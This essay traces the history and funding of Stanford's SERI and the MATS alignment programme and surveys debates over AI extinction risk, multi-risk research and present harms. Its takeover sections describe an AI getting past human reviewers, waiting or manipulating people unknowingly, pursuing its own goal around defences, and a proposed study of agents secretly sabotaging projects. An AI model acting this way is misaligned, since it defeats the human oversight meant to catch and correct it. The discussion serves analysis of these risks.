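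The trial had one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The organisers asked discussion leaders of an online AI safety course to suggest promising participants, interviewed those suggested, and paid the ones they selected to work ten hours a week. Each scholar worked through Hubinger's reading list, picked an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post, and wrote a clearer, expanded version of it. Hubinger used these essays to decide who could go on to two months of original research on one of the problems he had listed.

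This method of selecting people took few resources. Explaining someone else's argument well requires understanding it, and the essays were useful to other readers even when the people who wrote them did not advance. The method also meant that one person decided who advanced and which problems they worked on. The organisers planned from the start to add more mentors.

Luby co-directed the initiative under whose name MATS ran, but there is no evidence that he designed the programme, taught in it or chose its scholars. The announcement of the trial thanked Open Philanthropy and a member of BERI's staff, but mentioned neither Luby nor Edwards. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, announced a later cohort on SERI's behalf. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Jeyapragasan and other members of the student group with incubating MATS. It also credits them with founding SERI, leaving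 out the two professors. A group's account of its own alumni is likely to be generous, but the students' role in MATS fits the other records.

### The money for MATS

Open Philanthropy's awards for the first four cohorts, all made while MATS was still part of SERI, add up to $7,160,557:

| Cohort | Date of awards | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 |
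| Second | April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 |
| Third | October 2022 to April 2023 | BERI, AI Safety Support, Conjecture | $4,287,648 |
| Fourth | June 2023 | BERI, AI Safety Support | $1,669,782 |

Open Philanthropy described the first MATS cohort as a two-month programme for students. For the second, it also paid for talks, workshops and contact with alignment researchers in Berkeley. The third cohort was by far the most expensive, receiving $2,047,268 through BERI and $1,538,000 through the non-profit AI Safety Support. Its London branch, run with the AI company Conjecture, received $457,380 according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* and a further $245,000 according to its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. For the fourth cohort, AI Safety Support received about three times as much as BERI.

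The MATS total is three times the $2.38 million that Open Philanthropy gave for SERI's own work on all the risks, a figure that includes the last grant, made after MATS had left. None of the MATS money went to Stanford. SERI's budget therefore gives a misleading picture of what happened under its name, because the foundation spent far more on MATS, which dealt with one risk, than on everything else SERI did.

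### Independence and growth

MATS left SERI in the second half of 2023. In June, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* still called it SERI's programme. In November, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* described it as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI. The November award was for $2,641,368, more than SERI has received from Open Philanthropy in total.

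There is no known public explanation for the separation. MATS's practical ties to the initiative were already loose, since it worked mainly in Berkeley and London and other organisations handled its money. A programme of that size also had little to gain from belonging to a small university initiative with a much broader purpose.

The new name was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The added "&" reflected the scholars' work, which had moved well beyond theory even before the split. MATS's *Summer 2022* includes work by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins on "anomalous tokens", fragments of text that made GPT models malfunction and, in some cases, insult the user. Another paper from that cohort analysed the inner workings of small neural networks to see how they had learned a mathematical operation. By November 2023 the programme also covered governance.

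The cohorts have grown steadily. Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, lists 213 scholars across the first five programmes and 98 for summer 2025. It puts the summer 2026 cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest until then. These figures are less reliable than MATS's own but consistent with them. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gave a total of 446 fellows over four years. By June 2026 the total had passed 500, according to a call for applications circulated by the mailing list DMANET (2026).

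MATS now runs three cohorts a year. The first autumn cohort lasted from 28 September to 4 December 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and introduced a biosecurity track for people who study how advanced AI could contribute to a biological catastrophe. Three years after leaving SERI, MATS has returned to a combination of risks that SERI's founders taught from the beginning.

According to the June 2026 call, 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. MATS later reported 75 percent for everyone who finished before 2026, along with more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations. The later percentage may be lower because it includes people who had less time to find a job.

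It is harder to say how many of them work in AI safety because of MATS. Its applicants already wanted to work in the field, and the programme picked the most promising, so a good share would probably have entered it anyway. A fairer test would compare the careers of applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected with those of applicants it narrowly accepted. The case for a large effect is stronger for some individuals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

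## Disagreements over AI and over how to study catastrophic risks

Luby and Edwards taught about the threat from AI together for years but disagreed about how serious it was. Their disagreement became public in July 2023, in a Washington Post report on students who feared AI, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. According to the reporter, Luby seemed to find the arguments about rogue AI persuasive, and he had already reordered his AI lessons to help students see imminent risks. Luby said that no one needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid", meaning accept the whole outlook of effective altruism, to have genuine concerns. The statement on extinction that Luby signed is consistent with the reporter's description of his views.

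Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, problems he called "ultraserious", but some were more worried that a machine could become as smart as people and destroy humanity. He still thought climate change was a bigger threat than such a machine, although ChatGPT and later models had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

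### Whether AI takeover is a real extinction threat

The newspaper asked whether an AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity. "Not happening," Edwards said. There were "too many humans in the loop", meaning people who must approve a machine's actions or carry them out. He expected that to remain true for 20 or 30 years, until at least 2043.

This is a good reason when it comes to physical control. Data centres need people to supply electricity, replace broken parts and make new chips, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose the machines it ran on. Large technical systems, which Edwards studies, also tend to change slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related academic case against "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could far surpass human abilities in a short time. If AI advances gradually, people have time to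 notice problems and add safeguards.

Three years later, Edwards's reason looks much weaker for software. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Checking every step cancels much of the time saved, so users have an incentive to stop checking, and a person who must approve thousands of actions will not examine each one. The reason has probably held up better for power stations and chip factories. But an AI that still needed people could wait, or get them to work for it without their knowing what it intended.

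Some prominent experts have also become more worried. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom SERI had advertised as a speaker at its first conference, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Both chose to speak out, so their views are weak evidence of what the average expert thinks. Christiano's view is more informative because he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

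The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he started from a position close to Edwards's. Until recently he worried more about climate change. In January 2025 his main objection was that an AI would have to want to kill people, and he doubted that AI had wants. He now classes his old objections as "layer-1" arguments, the kind that come to mind first and already have well-known replies. He remains very uncertain, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He noted that lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. That calculation justifies work on a small risk only if the work lowers the risk.

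Other writers think that the whole discussion is too loose. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In an extinction, E is enormous, but Benthall objects that "AI" is not a precise hazard and that more mundane losses are far likelier. In terms of his formula, Edwards argues that people in the loop reduce humanity's vulnerability, V, and that each approval they hand over to a machine increases it. Benthall is right to ask for precision, but a vaguely described hazard can still be large.

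The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, considers extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Benthall noted that the warnings returned just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Commercial motives are relevant, but they do not all favor such warnings. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that such fears would hold the technology back, and in 2026 a departing AI company employee accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

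Edwards does not appear to have revisited his prediction in public, and his later talks were about climate change. In *Is Climate Change an Existential Risk?* (2024), he called climate change that threatens civilisation a "genuine possibility" within the coming century. He planned to present evidence that the Earth had already passed several tipping points, and that climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, might be considerably higher than recent official estimates. In an undated talk, *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, he said that if sensitivity is high, existing policies will fail to prevent warming of 3°C "or even much more".

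Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks the risk of extreme warming has fallen. Climate policy has lowered expected emissions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers it 95 percent likely that climate sensitivity is below 5°C. Edwards was a lead author of the panel's volume that narrowed the sensitivity range, so he and Ord seem to disagree mainly about whether the panel was too optimistic. Even if Edwards is right about the warming, it would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovered.

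Researchers can't run a trial AI takeover the way climate scientists can keep measuring sensitivity, but they can test the part of the dispute that depends on human control. They could secretly instruct AI agents to sabotage realistic projects and count how often human reviewers notice. They could also record how many important actions in power grids, banks and armed forces still need a person's approval. If reviewers caught nearly all the sabotage and operators kept the approvals in place, Edwards's confidence would look justified. If agents regularly got past reviewers while operators removed the approvals, his reason for confidence would fail long before 2043, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

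### Whether to study many risks together or put AI first

In August 2026, the directors of two centres that study several threats together, as SERI does, defended that approach to Feder. S. M. Amadae, who directs the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages, so making food supplies more resilient would help against all of them. The physicist Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, argued that the danger from AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command systems, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. He said that to understand the threats, "you have to look at their interconnections".

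Holz also said that students do not want to pick one threat and ignore the rest. His laboratory's summer fellowship has taken more than 100 students since 2022, on topics including wastewater surveillance for pandemics, the climate effects of nuclear winter and deception by AI agents. Cambridge's new master's degree in global risk had about 30 students from 14 countries in its first class. These numbers are good evidence that students want such programs, but not that the programs reduce risk.

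Studying risks separately also has drawbacks. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, observed that people who fear climate catastrophe and people who fear AI form two almost completely separate groups with little real interaction. They could learn from each other's methods. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, describe climate change as one of the most thoroughly studied risks and ask what the wider field can learn from that research.

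Holz's argument applies better to some AI dangers than to others. A researcher studying the risk that a faulty model gives bad advice to a general during a nuclear crisis needs to understand nuclear command as well as AI. If the worry is a superintelligence that pursues its own goal, knowledge of any one weapon or network helps less, because the machine could look for another way to reach it. On that view, the best protection is to make the AI safe in the first place, which is specialist work.

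In spring 2022 the student organisers of Stanford Effective Altruism split off a new group called Stanford AI Alignment. Gabriel Mukobi wrote in *The Tree of Life* that they did this because some members felt the old group had become only about AI, while some students interested in AI did not want to join an effective altruism group. Mukobi, then an undergraduate, assumed that alignment research was short of talented people and that many suitable students had never heard of it.

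He planned to invite students from across the university to an introductory session with free food and books, then use reading groups to find out who was suited to the field. The most promising would get regular one-to-one meetings and shared working sessions until they found jobs. He roughly estimated that four organisers, each working ten hours a week, could support 64 readers and 20 core members. He wanted to judge the group mainly by how many students took up useful alignment work because of it. He noted in June 2023 that the group had soon departed significantly from the plan. By that July, however, 100 students had completed its discussion courses.

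Open Philanthropy backed this approach heavily, spending nearly half a billion dollars, according to the Washington Post, on a "pipeline" of people to work against rogue AI. Its university fellowship paid undergraduate leaders of such groups up to $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for group expenses. The foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, justified the spending by saying that the theoretical risks from AI were not getting enough attention, partly because people considered them speculative. An additional researcher usually achieves more in a field with few others.

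Neglect was a strong argument for working on AI risk in 2016, when the foundation made it a priority, but the argument is weaker now. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had just won the Fields Medal, left pure research for AI safety in 2026, and Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told a national radio audience that fears of extinction were surging. MIT AI Alignment, a student group like Stanford's, counts more than 300 active members. The argument still has some force because, as Mukobi pointed out, many more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe.

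The two camps also overlap. SERI sponsored the student alignment group, and undergraduates at Chicago started an AI safety group inside Holz's laboratory. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to start the Cambridge centre, and the Washington Post lists him among the donors who brought fears of AI into the mainstream. The camps disagree mainly about how much weight each threat deserves. Liron Shapira, who interviews people about AI risk, pressed Holz on whether the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of several threats, gives AI misalignment too little weight. A programme that divides its time equally among threats could also give misalignment too little weight.

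Combined study seems better for first-year students, who have little basis yet for choosing a threat, while specialised training seems better for people about to do technical research. How a university should divide its money depends largely on the argument about AI takeover. If the chance of extinction from AI exceeds 10 percent within a decade, AI should get most of the money. If the chance is tiny, the case for combined study depends on how often it produces results that specialists would miss, like the SERI conference paper on fertiliser policy and nuclear winter. Counting such results, and the policies that changed because of them, would be a better test of combined study than counting enrolment.

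### Present harms and academic checks

Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told the Washington Post, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that the AI safety movement had drawn attention away from harms that AI was already causing and drowned out calls to remedy them. Their examples included racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage and models that use artists' work without payment.

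Levine replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but that both it and the theoretical risks came from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intend. He compared the foundation's work on AI with its work on pandemics, which also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus emerged.

His reply covers only some of the harms. If a bank's software discriminates without the bank intending it, better alignment methods might help. But a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them has done so on purpose, and a perfectly obedient model would not fix that. The comparison with pandemics is also weaker than it looks, because pandemics had happened many times before 2020.

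Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends addressing the more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. That is reasonable when the distant danger can safely be addressed later. The article also cited some evidence that AI progress had slowed, but rapid advances since then have weakened that part of its argument.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) offers a way to connect the two concerns. It argues that existential catastrophe could occur without a single powerful machine, if smaller disruptions from AI gradually weakened democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock caused them to fail together and civilisation collapsed for good. Luby's remarks about manipulation and a distorted sense of reality would fit this account. The argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to work on present harms, but it needs evidence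 that such harms accumulate in this way, since societies also adapt to disruption and repair the damage.

Researchers can measure whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns. They could show such warnings to one random group but not to another, and ask both how much they care about biased algorithms. They could also check whether grants and laws aimed at present harms declined as coverage of extinction grew. Gebru's objection would be strongest if the warnings made people care less about bias and those grants and laws had declined. It would be much weaker if concern about AI's present harms had grown along with concern about extinction.

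Edwards had a different complaint, about how the AI safety movement tests its ideas. He liked the readable writing on its online forums and found that they worked as a kind of peer review, because authors revised their posts in response to comments. But he said this process bypassed the precision of expert vetting and created "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

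Mukobi's plan seems to support him. The Washington Post quoted Mukobi's promise to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning professors who did not think alignment worth working on. The newspaper left out the rest of the sentence, which limited this to the time before the group had built a more solid reputation. Mukobi also hoped that members would publish at mainstream machine learning conferences, and he wanted the group to come under SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to share in their reputations. He was postponing the argument with sceptical professors, which is less troubling than avoiding it for good, but the group still meant to recruit students before it had faced the people best placed to find mistakes.

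Forums are fast, and anyone can object in public, but most readers already share the writers' assumptions, so a mistake that everyone makes can go uncorrected through hundreds of comments. Cremer and Kemp (2021) raised a related concern about the wider field in *Democratising Risk*. They urged researchers on existential risk to state their moral assumptions openly, adopt newer methods of risk assessment from other fields and include a wider range of people. SERI made some room for critics. Its 2023 conference included discussions of the ethics of "radical longtermism", according to *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*. Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. The published proceedings include a paper by Émile Torres, a well-known opponent of that view.

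In 2023, Edwards welcomed a new class on alignment in Stanford's computer science department. It would be "a regular Stanford class", taught by a new postdoctoral fellow rather than by students or outside experts. The fellow was almost certainly Max Lamparth. According to Stanford's page *Max Lamparth*, he created the university's introduction to AI safety, and Luby, Edwards and the computer scientist Clark Barrett advised his research and teaching.

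The class partly addressed both complaints. Most readings in the syllabus that Stanford (2024) published for that autumn were technical papers on current systems, and the topics included fairness and the limits of training data. Students reviewed one another's work, and the quality of their two reviews counted for a tenth of the grade. The syllabus also noted that white men in rich countries had written much of the literature on existential risk, and students were asked to consider how an author's position shapes an argument. One lecture covered whether an intelligent machine wants anything, the question that had troubled Gowers. But the class was mainly about the reliability of present systems, so it examined the takeover argument only in part.

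Other universities were doing the same. *About This Course* (2024), the page for an alignment class taught that winter, describes the class as about the fifth regular course on the subject at a major university, with all but one of the earlier courses less than six months old. Harvard has since added its own, described in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

Courses bring the subject into universities, but they do not show whether the forums' ideas were sound. Researchers could test those ideas by removing the authors' names from the most influential forum posts from before 2023 and asking specialists with no ties to the movement to look for errors. The researchers could also score the posts' predictions against what AI systems have done since, and do the same for journal articles from those years. If the posts did about as well as the articles, Edwards's complaint would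 be much weaker.
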